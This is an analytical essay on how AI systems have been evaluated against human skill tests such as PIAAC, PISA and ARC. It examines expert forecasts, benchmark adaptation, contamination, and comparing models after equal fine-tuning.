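The OECD used 20 questions it had already published from the 2006 and 2015 editions of PISA. They are mostly text and cover subjects like nutrition, disease control and climate change. PISA sorts its science questions into six levels, which range from recalling a simple fact to tasks like working out which hypothesis a study was designed to test.

Twelve experts from the earlier PIAAC work rated the questions and discussed the results online. The OECD then contacted 189 other computer scientists, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 finished the survey. These 33 worked alone. The two groups' average confidence that AI could answer the questions was:

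| Difficulty | 12 core experts | 33 other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

The OECD considered these results similar and went back to small panels, because recruiting the larger group had been slow and expensive. But the larger group was less confident at every difficulty level, and the gap grew from 5 points on the easiest questions to 11 on the hardest.

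As with the PIAAC averages, a figure near 50% may hide a split between confident optimists and confident pessimists.

### GPT-3.5's answers

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 16 of the 20 questions, and it answered 12 correctly, including all of those at Levels 1 and 2. If we count an average rating above 50% as a "yes", the results compare with the ratings as follows:

| | GPT-3.5 was right | GPT-3.5 was wrong |
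|---|---|---|
| Experts said yes | 11 | 2 |
| Experts said no | 1 | 2 |

The ratings matched GPT-3.5's results on 13 of the 16 questions. The experts' average ratings for the other three were all fairly close to 50%. GPT-3.5 correctly answered one that they had rated at 47%, and got two wrong that they had rated "yes", at 55% and 62%.

The OECD concluded that experts, although often uncertain, can correctly assess what current AI can do, but 16 questions are weak evidence for that. Someone who said yes to every question would have matched GPT-3.5's results on 12 of them, only one fewer than the experts. If the experts' three "no" ratings were assigned to questions at random, there would be about a one in seven chance that at least two landed on questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, which is enough to equal the experts' score.

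The ratings by difficulty are more encouraging, because the experts expected AI to have more trouble with the questions that students find harder, and GPT-3.5 did. If anything, the experts were too cautious, since their average confidence over the 20 questions was 61%, while GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75% of the 16 questions it was given without any preparation for PISA.

The OECD also gives two release dates for GPT-3.5. One is March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings. The other, on its page *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the researchers used the November version, it may have included improvements that the experts couldn't have known about.

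### What a success or a failure proves

The experts rated what current techniques could do if a well-funded team adapted them to PISA, but the researchers tested GPT-3.5 as released, without such a team. In that test, the budget *B* and the time *M* from the earlier definition were both zero.

If GPT-3.5 answers a question with no preparation, the experts who said yes were right, because extra money or time can't make a question unanswerable. If it fails, they could still be right, because a team might have succeeded by fine-tuning it, showing it some solved examples or choosing a different model.

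We therefore have to read the table again:

| | GPT-3.5 was right | GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts said yes | 11 ratings confirmed | 2 unresolved |
| Experts said no | 1 rating refuted | 2 unresolved |

The OECD counts the 55% and 62% ratings as mistakes, but a team that adapted a model to PISA might have proved them right, and might also have proved the two apparently correct "no" ratings wrong. On the claim they were asked to judge, the experts were right about 11 questions and wrong about one, and we don't know about the other four.

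This kind of check can catch experts who are too pessimistic, but not those who are too optimistic. An expert who gave every question 100% would have had 12 ratings confirmed and none refuted.

Even a success isn't quite conclusive. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right a quarter of the time. The questions had also been public for years (the OECD published a book of sample questions in 2009), so GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them and their answers. Asking each question several times, with different wording and numbers, would reduce both problems.

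Testing the optimists' "yes" ratings would require someone to attempt the adaptation. A team could still do this for the 2022 ratings by taking an open model from that year and using only methods published by then. If a well-funded team tried hard and still failed on the four unresolved questions, that would be good evidence against the "yes" ratings.

### GPT models and 15-year-olds

The OECD also compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with students in all three PISA subjects. It published the results in July 2023, with the mathematics scores in the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* and the reading and science scores on its page about AI and education:

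| Subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | Below both models |
| Science | 66% | 84% | Below both models |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | 51% |

The mathematics scores are less certain than they look. In the blog post *ChatGPT and PISA*, Schleicher reported a rise from 28% to 46% between March 2022 and March 2023, more than three times the improvement in the table. It isn't clear why the figures differ. In both sets of figures, GPT-4 was worse at mathematics than the average student.

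The PIAAC experts had also expected AI to do better at reading than at working with numbers, so the general pattern supports them. But we can't tell from it which side was right about numeracy. The pessimists could point out that even GPT-4, released six months after the second round of ratings, got most of the PISA mathematics questions wrong. The optimists could reply that nobody had adapted it to the test. PISA mathematics is also a different test from PIAAC numeracy, so we can't compare GPT-4's 40% directly with the experts' 66%.

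### The forecast for 2026

According to the OECD, most of the experts expected AI to be able to answer all the PIAAC literacy and numeracy questions by 2026, which was their most testable claim.

In literacy, the raters expected progress to continue because companies were investing heavily in language technology. They thought there had been little progress in numeracy since 2016, but they pointed to two recent changes. Researchers had released large sets of mathematical problems in 2021, which made it easier to train and test models. Researchers were also paying more attention to multimodal models, which suit PIAAC's mix of formats.

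The experts rated the questions separately, and the OECD went by the majority, so the forecast for "all the questions" means only that, for each question, most experts thought AI would be able to answer it, presumably after the same sort of adaptation as before. The forecast could be right even if no single system got a perfect score. If a system had a 98% chance of answering each of the 56 numeracy questions correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right only about a third of the time, but most people would still say that it could do the test.

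The OECD's *Generative AI in the classroom* (2023), a background paper for a meeting on schools, soon dropped these qualifications. It took the forecast to mean that by 2026 many workers would have "reading and writing proficiency comparable or lower than that of computers". But PIAAC doesn't test writing, and the experts had rated a system that someone could build, not one that people would already be using.

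As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a recent model's results on PIAAC's own questions. One likely reason is that the OECD reuses many of the questions in later surveys, so it can't release them without spoiling the test.

*Have We Reached AGI?* (Akpan, 2024) mentions PIAAC and compares language models with the literacy of American adults, but no model in the study answered a PIAAC question. Akpan subtracted 12%, the share of adults who are proficient readers, from Claude 3 Opus's published score of 96.3% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The result, 84.3 points, has no clear meaning because the 96.3% is a share of questions and the 12% is a share of people.

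### The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026

School and university entrance exams are the nearest substitute for the text questions. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested 20 models on ENEM 2024, a Brazilian university entrance exam that more than four million students took. All 20 beat the students' average in languages, humanities and natural sciences. OpenAI's o3 scored 100% in languages and at least 94% in every other subject. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below the students' average only in mathematics.

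American school tests give a similar result. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) used 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress and placed 11 models on the same ability scale as the students. The strong general-purpose models scored above the average student in every grade.

Real systems also caught up quickly in mathematics. In *Assessment of Evolving Large Language Models in Upper Secondary Mathematics*, Setälä, Sikström and colleagues (2025) gave models the exam that Finnish students take at the end of upper secondary school. The first models they tested earned middling grades, but later ones got perfect or nearly perfect scores, good enough for university admission.

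The evidence is weaker for questions with pictures. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) collected 122 PISA questions that can't be answered without an image. GPT-4o did best, with 71.0% in English. The models had particular trouble with questions about shapes and space, such as counting the dice in a construction seen from above, which resembles PIAAC's bottle question. The models did worse than students on the mathematics questions for which Haller and colleagues could find official difficulty scores.

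These results are old by current standards, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They may also be slightly too high, because the questions come from 2012 or earlier and have long been public. Haller and colleagues checked for memorisation by removing the images. One small model's average score fell from 60.0% to 34.8%, and they concluded that the models had not trained on the questions. But the drop shows only that this model needed the images for many of its answers. It could still have memorised others, and the check didn't include GPT-4o.

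Newer models are much better at reading documents. In *PUMA* (2026), a set of questions about Polish images and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63 on document questions and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 85, though it still made mistakes. On the benchmark's other measure, the scores were 73.9 and 91.2.

None of these tests used a sample of adults. A system that beats 15-year-olds won't necessarily beat people aged 16 to 65, who have forgotten some of what they learned at school but have more experience with budgets and official letters.

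Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to close this kind of gap. They start with the share of test-takers who answered a question correctly. A language model then estimates what share of the whole world's population would do so, taking into account age, schooling and how much people forget. They convert this share, *p*, into a difficulty level:

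> *L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. The method might eventually put PISA and PIAAC results on a common scale, but Romero and colleagues didn't include PIAAC. They also left out questions that need pictures, where the forecast is most in doubt.

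The literacy forecast was very probably right. PIAAC's reading questions are short and practical, and models from 2025 already did better than the average student on exams that seem at least as hard. The numeracy forecast was probably right for nearly all the questions, especially since it allows a team to adapt the model. The most likely exceptions are questions like the one about the partly hidden bottles, where the difficulty is in seeing rather than calculating. The OECD could find out at very little cost by giving a few current models all 113 questions while keeping the questions private.

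### Questions that no longer need a project

In 2021, the experts often had GPT-3 in mind. According to the OECD, GPT-3 had averaged 44% on 57 academic tests in 2020, while most other models did little better than chance. The experts could reasonably assume that a team would have to do a lot of work before such a model could pass PIAAC.

ChatGPT made much of that work unnecessary. According to the OECD, OpenAI started from an upgraded version of GPT-3 and fine-tuned it on examples of people following instructions well. People then ranked different answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it further. This adapted the model to following instructions in general rather than to any particular test. Once OpenAI had done this, anyone could paste in an exam question and get an answer.

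*Generative AI in the classroom* reports that GPT-4, with no specific training, scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the bottom 10%. Image input affected GPT-4's results on some exams. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, it did better than about 80% of test-takers with image input and about 62% without it.

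When a released model can answer the questions, the experts' main disputes largely disappear. They don't have to decide whether USD 1 million is enough, because the extra cost is close to zero. They also have less reason to argue about narrow and general systems when the same model handles a newspaper article, a table and a legal problem. An expert who wants a single system to master every question could still object, but would have to point to specific failures that anyone can inspect.

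The assumption still matters for questions that models get wrong, because someone has to judge whether a few weeks of fine-tuning would fix the failure or whether fixing it would take a new idea. After the PISA study, the OECD decided to combine direct tests of AI with expert judgement, using experts to interpret the tests and to assess skills that no good test measures. A panel rating PIAAC today could start by running a model on the whole test, and would then have to imagine a development project only for the questions the model missed.

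## Does passing after adaptation show the ability the test is meant to measure?

Suppose a team works for a few months on the PIAAC questions that current models still miss and builds a system that answers nearly all of them. That would count as a success for AI under the OECD's rules, but it wouldn't show that the system can read or handle numbers as well as an adult with the same score.

Experts' ratings of a hypothetical system are easily misreported as a result about a whole class of tasks. In the foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Schleicher wrote that the pilot had shown that "AI outperformed the majority of humans on basic information processing tasks". No AI had taken the test, and the claim was based on experts' ratings of a system that did not exist.

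### Why a score is better evidence about a person

The OECD tests whether people can find a library book about genetically modified food because it wants to know how well they read everything else, from prescriptions to work emails. Its literacy questions sample three kinds of reading: finding information in a text, working out how its parts relate, and judging it with the help of outside knowledge. A score is useful only if it predicts how someone would do on texts outside the sample.

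For people, passing a test usually does show the ability it is meant to measure. Hardly anyone practises for PIAAC, so it measures how people normally read. People also use the same vocabulary and reasoning to read a newspaper as they do to read a job posting, so someone who understands one can usually understand the other. An adult's score would not predict how well they read other texts if they had obtained the questions and learned the answers, and nobody would take that score seriously.

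An adaptation team prepares its system for the exact types of question in the test, and what the system learns may not work on other tasks. For example, a system might correctly answer 90% of questions of the types in PIAAC but manage only 20% of other reading tasks. If PIAAC's types make up a tenth of what adults read, the system can handle 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27% of adult reading, much less than we would expect from a person who scored 90%.

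The OECD's experts expected something like this when they called the classifier design brittle and said that narrow solutions would have no practical use beyond PIAAC. An adult who answers the telephone question correctly has almost certainly understood the page, but if a program gets the same answer by matching words, which some of the experts called "shallow" processing, we learn only that the page and the question share some wording.

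An adapted system might still be a good general reader. When a team fine-tunes a large language model on 800 practice questions, the model can already read many kinds of text, and the practice may teach it only the format. The score alone can't distinguish this system from the brittle one, and neither can more questions of the same types. Telling them apart requires types of question that the team didn't prepare for.

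### Chollet's argument about buying skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a broader version of this argument in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". AI researchers had long compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games. Chollet objected that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a fixed task by building knowledge into it or giving it unlimited training data. The score then reflects the developers' work and does not show how well the system copes with anything new.

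If a team could list every possible mileage logbook with its correct reimbursement, a program that looked up the answer would never get PIAAC's logbook question wrong, but it would be useless for checking a phone bill.

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition depends on four terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | What the system knows before it starts learning the task | A reimbursement formula that the team wrote |
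| Experience | What it learns from training or practice | Thousands of practice logbooks |
| Generalisation difficulty | How far the test goes beyond what the practice covered | A two-day trip, when every practice trip lasted one day |
| Scope | The range of tasks that the measurement covers | Logbooks only, or all of numeracy |

For a chosen level of skill, the main idea of his formula is:

> Intelligence ≈ average, over the tasks in the scope, of generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

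The full version also weights tasks by their value and considers the different courses of training a system might receive. All three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to work out after finding the simplest program that fits the training examples.

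Suppose two systems both answer the logbook question correctly. The first contains the formula and has practised on thousands of nearly identical logbooks, so we give it priors of 0.5, experience of 0.45 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.05. It scores 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, on Chollet's measure. The second has never seen a logbook, so we give it priors of 0.3, experience of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. It scores 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2, which is more than 20 times higher, although both systems would get the same mark on PIAAC.

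These numbers are invented. Nobody can calculate the real ones, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The formula is better read as a list of what a fair comparison must take into account.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

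The objection has a more basic problem when applied to PIAAC, which was designed to test literacy and numeracy, not intelligence. Nobody lowers an adult's reading score because they spent 12 years at school. A model that reads almost anything well because it trained on most of the internet would do poorly on Chollet's measure of intelligence, but it would be literate in every sense that matters to the OECD. So heavy training alone is not a reason to reject an adapted system's PIAAC score. The objection does apply when the training covered only what was in the test.

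### How the ARC benchmarks treat systems built for them

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a test meant to make skill hard to gain through heavy training. (It is unrelated to the set of school science questions also called ARC.) Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, so practising one rule thousands of times helps little.

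ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now maintains three versions. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get more credit on a level if they take fewer actions compared with people, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly.

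Counting actions measures how much experience a system needs during a game, but not the knowledge it brings to it. ARC Prize does not limit the computing power or money developers spend on the underlying model's general training. Instead, it tries to keep generalisation difficulty high by publishing some puzzles for practice and keeping others private.

The foundation treats general models differently from systems built specially for ARC. Its Verified Leaderboard is mainly for public models from large companies, and a commercial service must bring in more than USD 10 million a month to qualify. The foundation's reasoning is that a company with so many paying customers is under pressure to make a model that does more than pass benchmarks.

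When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported that the official leaderboard gave every model the same instructions and did not allow custom *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the state of the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves, and people can build a lot of knowledge about a game into it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are a very small sample, but the difference between these scores is a clear case of brittleness.

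Specially built systems have their own annual competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware and winners must publish their code. Like the team the OECD imagines, the competitors know what type of puzzle to expect, but they never see the puzzles used to decide the prizes.

Their results have improved a lot. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, the 2025 winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The best general models scored only 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. We can't rank Astra against the Tufa Labs system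 from these scores, because they come from different sets of private games and the competition restricts hardware.

Because the puzzles were private, the winners' scores can't come from memorised answers. How much more the scores show depends on what the teams built into their systems. ARC Prize explains that Reki, which came second at the competition's first milestone in June, uses hand-written rules to direct its exploratory clicks towards small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. These rules mostly encode useful knowledge about video games.

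*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that relies more on a general method and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. For each game, its agents form hypotheses about the rules, test them a few actions at a time, and record in files which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. No weights were trained on the test games, although one of the chosen entries used weights from earlier reinforcement learning. A procedure for testing hypotheses should carry over to other problems much better than a preference for clicking on buttons, but the ARC score doesn't show which of the two a system relied on.

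When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's system, it also checks for overfitting by comparing the system's scores on public and private puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard, the scores must be within 3 percentage points of each other. The permitted gap is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC Prize finds that a team has targeted its private puzzles, it can remove the results and ban the team.

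The OECD could use this arrangement if anyone ever builds a system for PIAAC. It could give the developers the description of the test and the nine sample questions it prepared for the experts in 2022, and keep the other questions private. A good score would then show that the system could handle PIAAC questions its developers hadn't seen, but not that it could read a kind of document that PIAAC leaves out.

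### Training models towards one benchmark or many

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) studied how narrow a model becomes when developers prepare it for a particular test. It did this by changing *pretraining*, the general training that comes before any fine-tuning.

The researchers took a sample of 10 million web documents and practice questions from ten standard benchmarks. They converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers, then ranked the documents by their similarity to each question. Each document's score was its best rank for any question. They trained a simple program to recognise high-scoring documents, applied it to a collection of 24 trillion tokens and kept the top 10%.

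They then trained new models, each with 7 billion weights, on 140 billion tokens of text. For some models they selected the text to match a single benchmark, and for another they matched all ten. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark the text was chosen to match | MMLU (academic subjects) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (what happens next) | WinoGrande (who or what a pronoun means) | Average of all ten |
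|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

The model trained for each benchmark came first on it, or close enough to first that chance could explain the gap. The model trained for HellaSwag did only slightly better on MMLU than random guessing, which scores 25%. The model trained for all ten benchmarks had the highest average, though it didn't come first on any single one. A model trained on unfiltered text, apparently at the same scale, averaged 56.0%, which was higher than five of the ten specialised models.

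Contamination doesn't explain this. The researchers had removed text that overlapped with the test questions, and leaving it in raised the score only from 62.3% to 62.5%. A model's score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its other abilities even when the team follows every rule about test data.

The researchers next selected text to match 39 other benchmarks, which had no overlap with the original ten. They trained these models on ten times as much text:

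| How the researchers chose the text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| With DCLM-Baseline, an existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained for the ten standard benchmarks fell to last place on the other 39. The one trained for the 39 scored 65.0% on the ten, compared with 63.3% for a model trained on unfiltered text. This gain seems to come from variety, because when the researchers added the 39 benchmarks gradually, the first five brought no improvement on the ten, but performance then rose steadily. Still, training for the 39 was hardly better than using the existing filter, which doesn't select text by its similarity to benchmark questions.

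The study describes the first row of the table as a case of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Although the ten benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense and language, they weren't broad enough to stand for general ability, at least for a model trained to do well on them.

PIAAC's team would probably lose less, because it would fine-tune a model that already had broad training, whereas these researchers trained each model from scratch on selected text. The rows of the second table also differ by only about 2 points, and larger models did best with less selective filtering. The researchers didn't check whether the differences persist after later training.

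The results suggest that what the team practises on matters more than whether it practises. Practising on logbooks, maps, graphs and photographs would probably produce a more general system than practising on bar charts alone, so a good score on the whole numeracy test is better evidence of numeracy than a good score on any one type of question. But PIAAC would give the team few targets by the standards of this study.

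### Good arithmetic behind a wrong answer

Adapted systems can get credit for abilities they lack, but without adaptation, a system can fail a question for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested.

The best example is PIAAC's packaged-bottles question, which on its own is a misleading measure of a computer's numeracy. The OECD notes that the numerical reasoning is easy for a machine, and that the experts' very low rating came from the difficulty of recognising partly hidden bottles in a photograph.

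The problem arises because the test was designed for people, and its designers don't try to measure abilities that nearly everyone has, since that would reveal no differences. Suppose a correct answer requires seeing every bottle and counting them, and an adult sees them all 99% of the time. Almost all of an adult's wrong answers are then counting errors. A program that counts perfectly but sees all the bottles only 30% of the time scores 30%, and all its errors come from failing to see bottles.

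Adaptation can make the test a fairer measure of counting here. A team that trains the program on photographs of packaged goods might raise recognition to 95%, and the score would rise to 95% even though the program counts no better than before. A simpler check is to give the program a list of the bottles and see whether it gets the total right, much as researchers replaced pictures of tables with correct HTML. That would test only the arithmetic, although it wouldn't count as answering PIAAC's question.

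Whether the original failure matters depends on what someone wants to know. A shop that wants to count its stock from photographs can't use a program that misses most of the bottles, no matter how good its arithmetic is. But a researcher who wants to know whether AI can count should ignore that failure.

ARC Prize has run into the same problem with memory. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI then changed two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, condensed a long history so that the model could continue. Scores tripled, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

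OpenAI's settings are quite different from the harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, because they are available for any long task and OpenAI had not taught the model anything about the games. ARC Prize now reports one result with its standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects, and another with a "provider adapter", which uses the company's own memory features. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

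The higher score seems closer to what Astra can do in ordinary use, and people take the test with their own memories working normally. One could still argue that keeping track of what you have learned is part of learning a new game, so a model that needs help with it deserves the lower score. The lower score is also more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

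### When an employer needs only a narrow system

A good reply to the complaint about narrow systems is that some users need only a narrow system. An insurer that receives thousands of similar letters wants them answered correctly, regardless of what else its software can do or how many examples it needed to learn the job. If adaptation achieves that, the insurer should judge the software by its score on those letters after adaptation. A general model's score before adaptation could lead the insurer to reject a project that would have worked.

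This doesn't contradict Chollet. ARC Prize accepts that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal and objects only to treating it as a measure of intelligence. Skill gained through adaptation is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how intelligent a system is, but the insurer only has to decide whether the adaptation is reasonably priced.

That depends on how often the task comes up and how costly the mistakes are. If adaptation costs *C*, there are *n* letters, each automated letter saves *s* in wages, a share *e* of the answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs *k*, the project pays when:

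> *n*(*s* − *e* × *k*) > *C*

Suppose *C* is USD 1 million, *s* is USD 3, *e* is 5% and *k* is USD 40. Errors cost an average of USD 2 per letter, leaving a saving of USD 1 per letter, so the insurer breaks even after a million letters. An insurer with two million letters a year would recover its money in six months, while one with 20,000 a year would need 50 years.

Brittleness also matters to the insurer if the letters change. If a new claims form doubled the error rate to 10%, errors would cost an average of USD 4 per letter, and the company would lose USD 1 on each letter the system handled. A narrow system is a safe choice only if the work changes little, or if the company can spot unfamiliar letters and pass them to a clerk.

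The test must also resemble the work. A trial on a random sample of last month's letters, held out from training, meets this condition almost by definition. Narrow systems are often very useful, but the experts saw no practical use for one limited to PIAAC, because PIAAC doesn't resemble the work.

The team's method might carry over from PIAAC to the insurer. If a team can prepare a system for an unfamiliar type of question within the budget, and the system succeeds on new questions, the insurer has some reason to expect a similar project to work on its letters. The insurer may even have an advantage, since its archives probably contain years of letters with the clerks' replies, whereas the PIAAC team would have to write much of its own practice material. The evidence is weaker if the PIAAC team needed a trick that depended on the layout of a particular question.

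The reply fails for jobs made up of many occasional tasks. An office manager might read a lease on Monday, a safety notice on Tuesday and a complaint from a supplier on Wednesday, and not see another lease for a year. No one would pay for a separate system for each kind of document. Software could take over this reading only if one system could handle documents its makers hadn't planned for, and a narrow system's test score doesn't show that it can.

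The OECD's estimate that AI could affect the literacy tasks of 59% of the workforce includes both kinds of worker, because it doesn't consider whether people read the same sort of document each day. The estimate would apply to the insurer's clerks even if the experts had been rating a separate system for each type of question, but it would apply to the office manager only if they had been rating a general one.

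## Should models be compared before or after the same preparation?

An insurer that decides to automate its letters still has to choose a model to adapt. The model with the highest score on a reading benchmark may not be the best choice, because developers give their models different amounts of practice on tasks like those in the benchmark. The top model may lead because of practice that the insurer is about to give whichever model it chooses.

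Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, distinguish this kind of practice from contamination, because a model can get it without seeing any test questions. Developers provide it in several ways, none of which breaks any rules. Some mix questions and answers into a model's general training. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks, which is a mild form of the benchmark-targeted pretraining described in the previous section.

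Training on a test's tasks helps some models more than others, so we can't correct the scores by subtracting a standard number of points. *LeakScale* (2026) compared copies of the same models that had trained on different halves of a benchmark's tasks. Exposure to a task raised accuracy in every case, even after the researchers reformulated the task. On database queries it helped Gemma more than three times as much as Mistral, but on Python programs it helped Mistral more.

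### Train first, then test

Researchers can instead give every model the same practice. This was normal in the 2010s, when benchmarks came with a training set and everyone trained on it before taking the test. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, most testers switched to putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The older approach, now called *train-before-test*, works like this:

1. Collect training examples of the same task as the benchmark, without any of the test questions.
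2. Fine-tune a separate copy of each model on these examples.
3. Use held-back practice questions to choose settings such as the step size, since the same setting may not suit every model.
4. Give all the copies the test and rank them.

In an invented example, the developer of Model A included thousands of multiple-choice reading questions in its general training, and the developer of Model B included none:

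| | Score as released | Score after the same 5,000 practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 75% |
| Model B | 58% | 83% |

Model A gains little because it already has most of the benefit of this kind of practice. The insurer should choose A if it wants to use a model as it comes, and B if it plans to fine-tune one.

The method assumes that practice eventually stops helping. With only 50 practice questions, B might reach 64% and still look weaker, so the training has to be long enough to remove A's head start.

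### What happened to the lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). They split the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention this kind of practice around then.

Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the researchers had to allow for that. They estimated the number of calculations in each model's general training as six times its weights times its training tokens, and then fitted this equation to the scores:

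> *A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its training computation and *r* is the score from random guessing. *c* is the value of log *C* above which models start to beat guessing, and *α* is how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation.

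As released, the newer models were 7 points ahead on MMLU and 19 points ahead on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, often from scores no better than guessing, while newer ones gained little. After fine-tuning, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

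That doesn't quite prove the groups were equal. In a related analysis, the remaining difference was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2), so a real gap of about 6 points on GSM8K could have gone unnoticed.

To check that the method can remove an advantage, the researchers created one on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and these copies then beat the originals by about as much as the newer models had. When the researchers gave both the copies and the originals more training, the lead disappeared.

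Newer models seem to have scored higher on MMLU mainly because they were better at choosing a lettered option, rather than because they knew more. In the usual versions of HellaSwag and the ARC science questions, the model doesn't see a list of options. The tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no advantage. When the researchers rewrote these questions with four lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models took a clear lead. Newer models also lost their lead on MMLU when the researchers removed its lettered options.

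GSM8K is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems surely teaches a model some mathematics as well as what the test looks like. If developers had taught the newer models arithmetic during general training, those models really were better at arithmetic when released, and the older ones caught up by learning it too. Equal scores after training would then show that the older models could acquire the skill, which doesn't mean the newer models' skill was an illusion.

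Equal training also changed how individual models ranked. Among 56 models, the average change on GSM8K was 7.7 places, and one model moved 21. The best score available at each level of computation had improved since November 2023, but the improvement was only a sixth as large after equal training.

Comparing models at equal computation, though, hides progress in getting similar performance from smaller models. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but has almost nine times as many weights. The newer, smaller model is far cheaper to run and fine-tune, so the insurer would have good reason to prefer it.

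Even after the adjustment, newer models stayed significantly ahead on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, whereas most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut each question to four options, the gap shrank from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Better-matched practice might have closed the rest of the gap, or the newer models might really have been slightly better.

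### Sudden jumps with scale

Small models often do no better than guessing on a benchmark, while models above a certain size improve sharply. Researchers call this *emergence*. It worries some of them because they can't use tests of small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² training calculations, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After the models had practised on 64,000 questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰, which is 17 times less and close to the figure for Pythia 410M. Scores also rose more steadily instead of jumping. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% after it.

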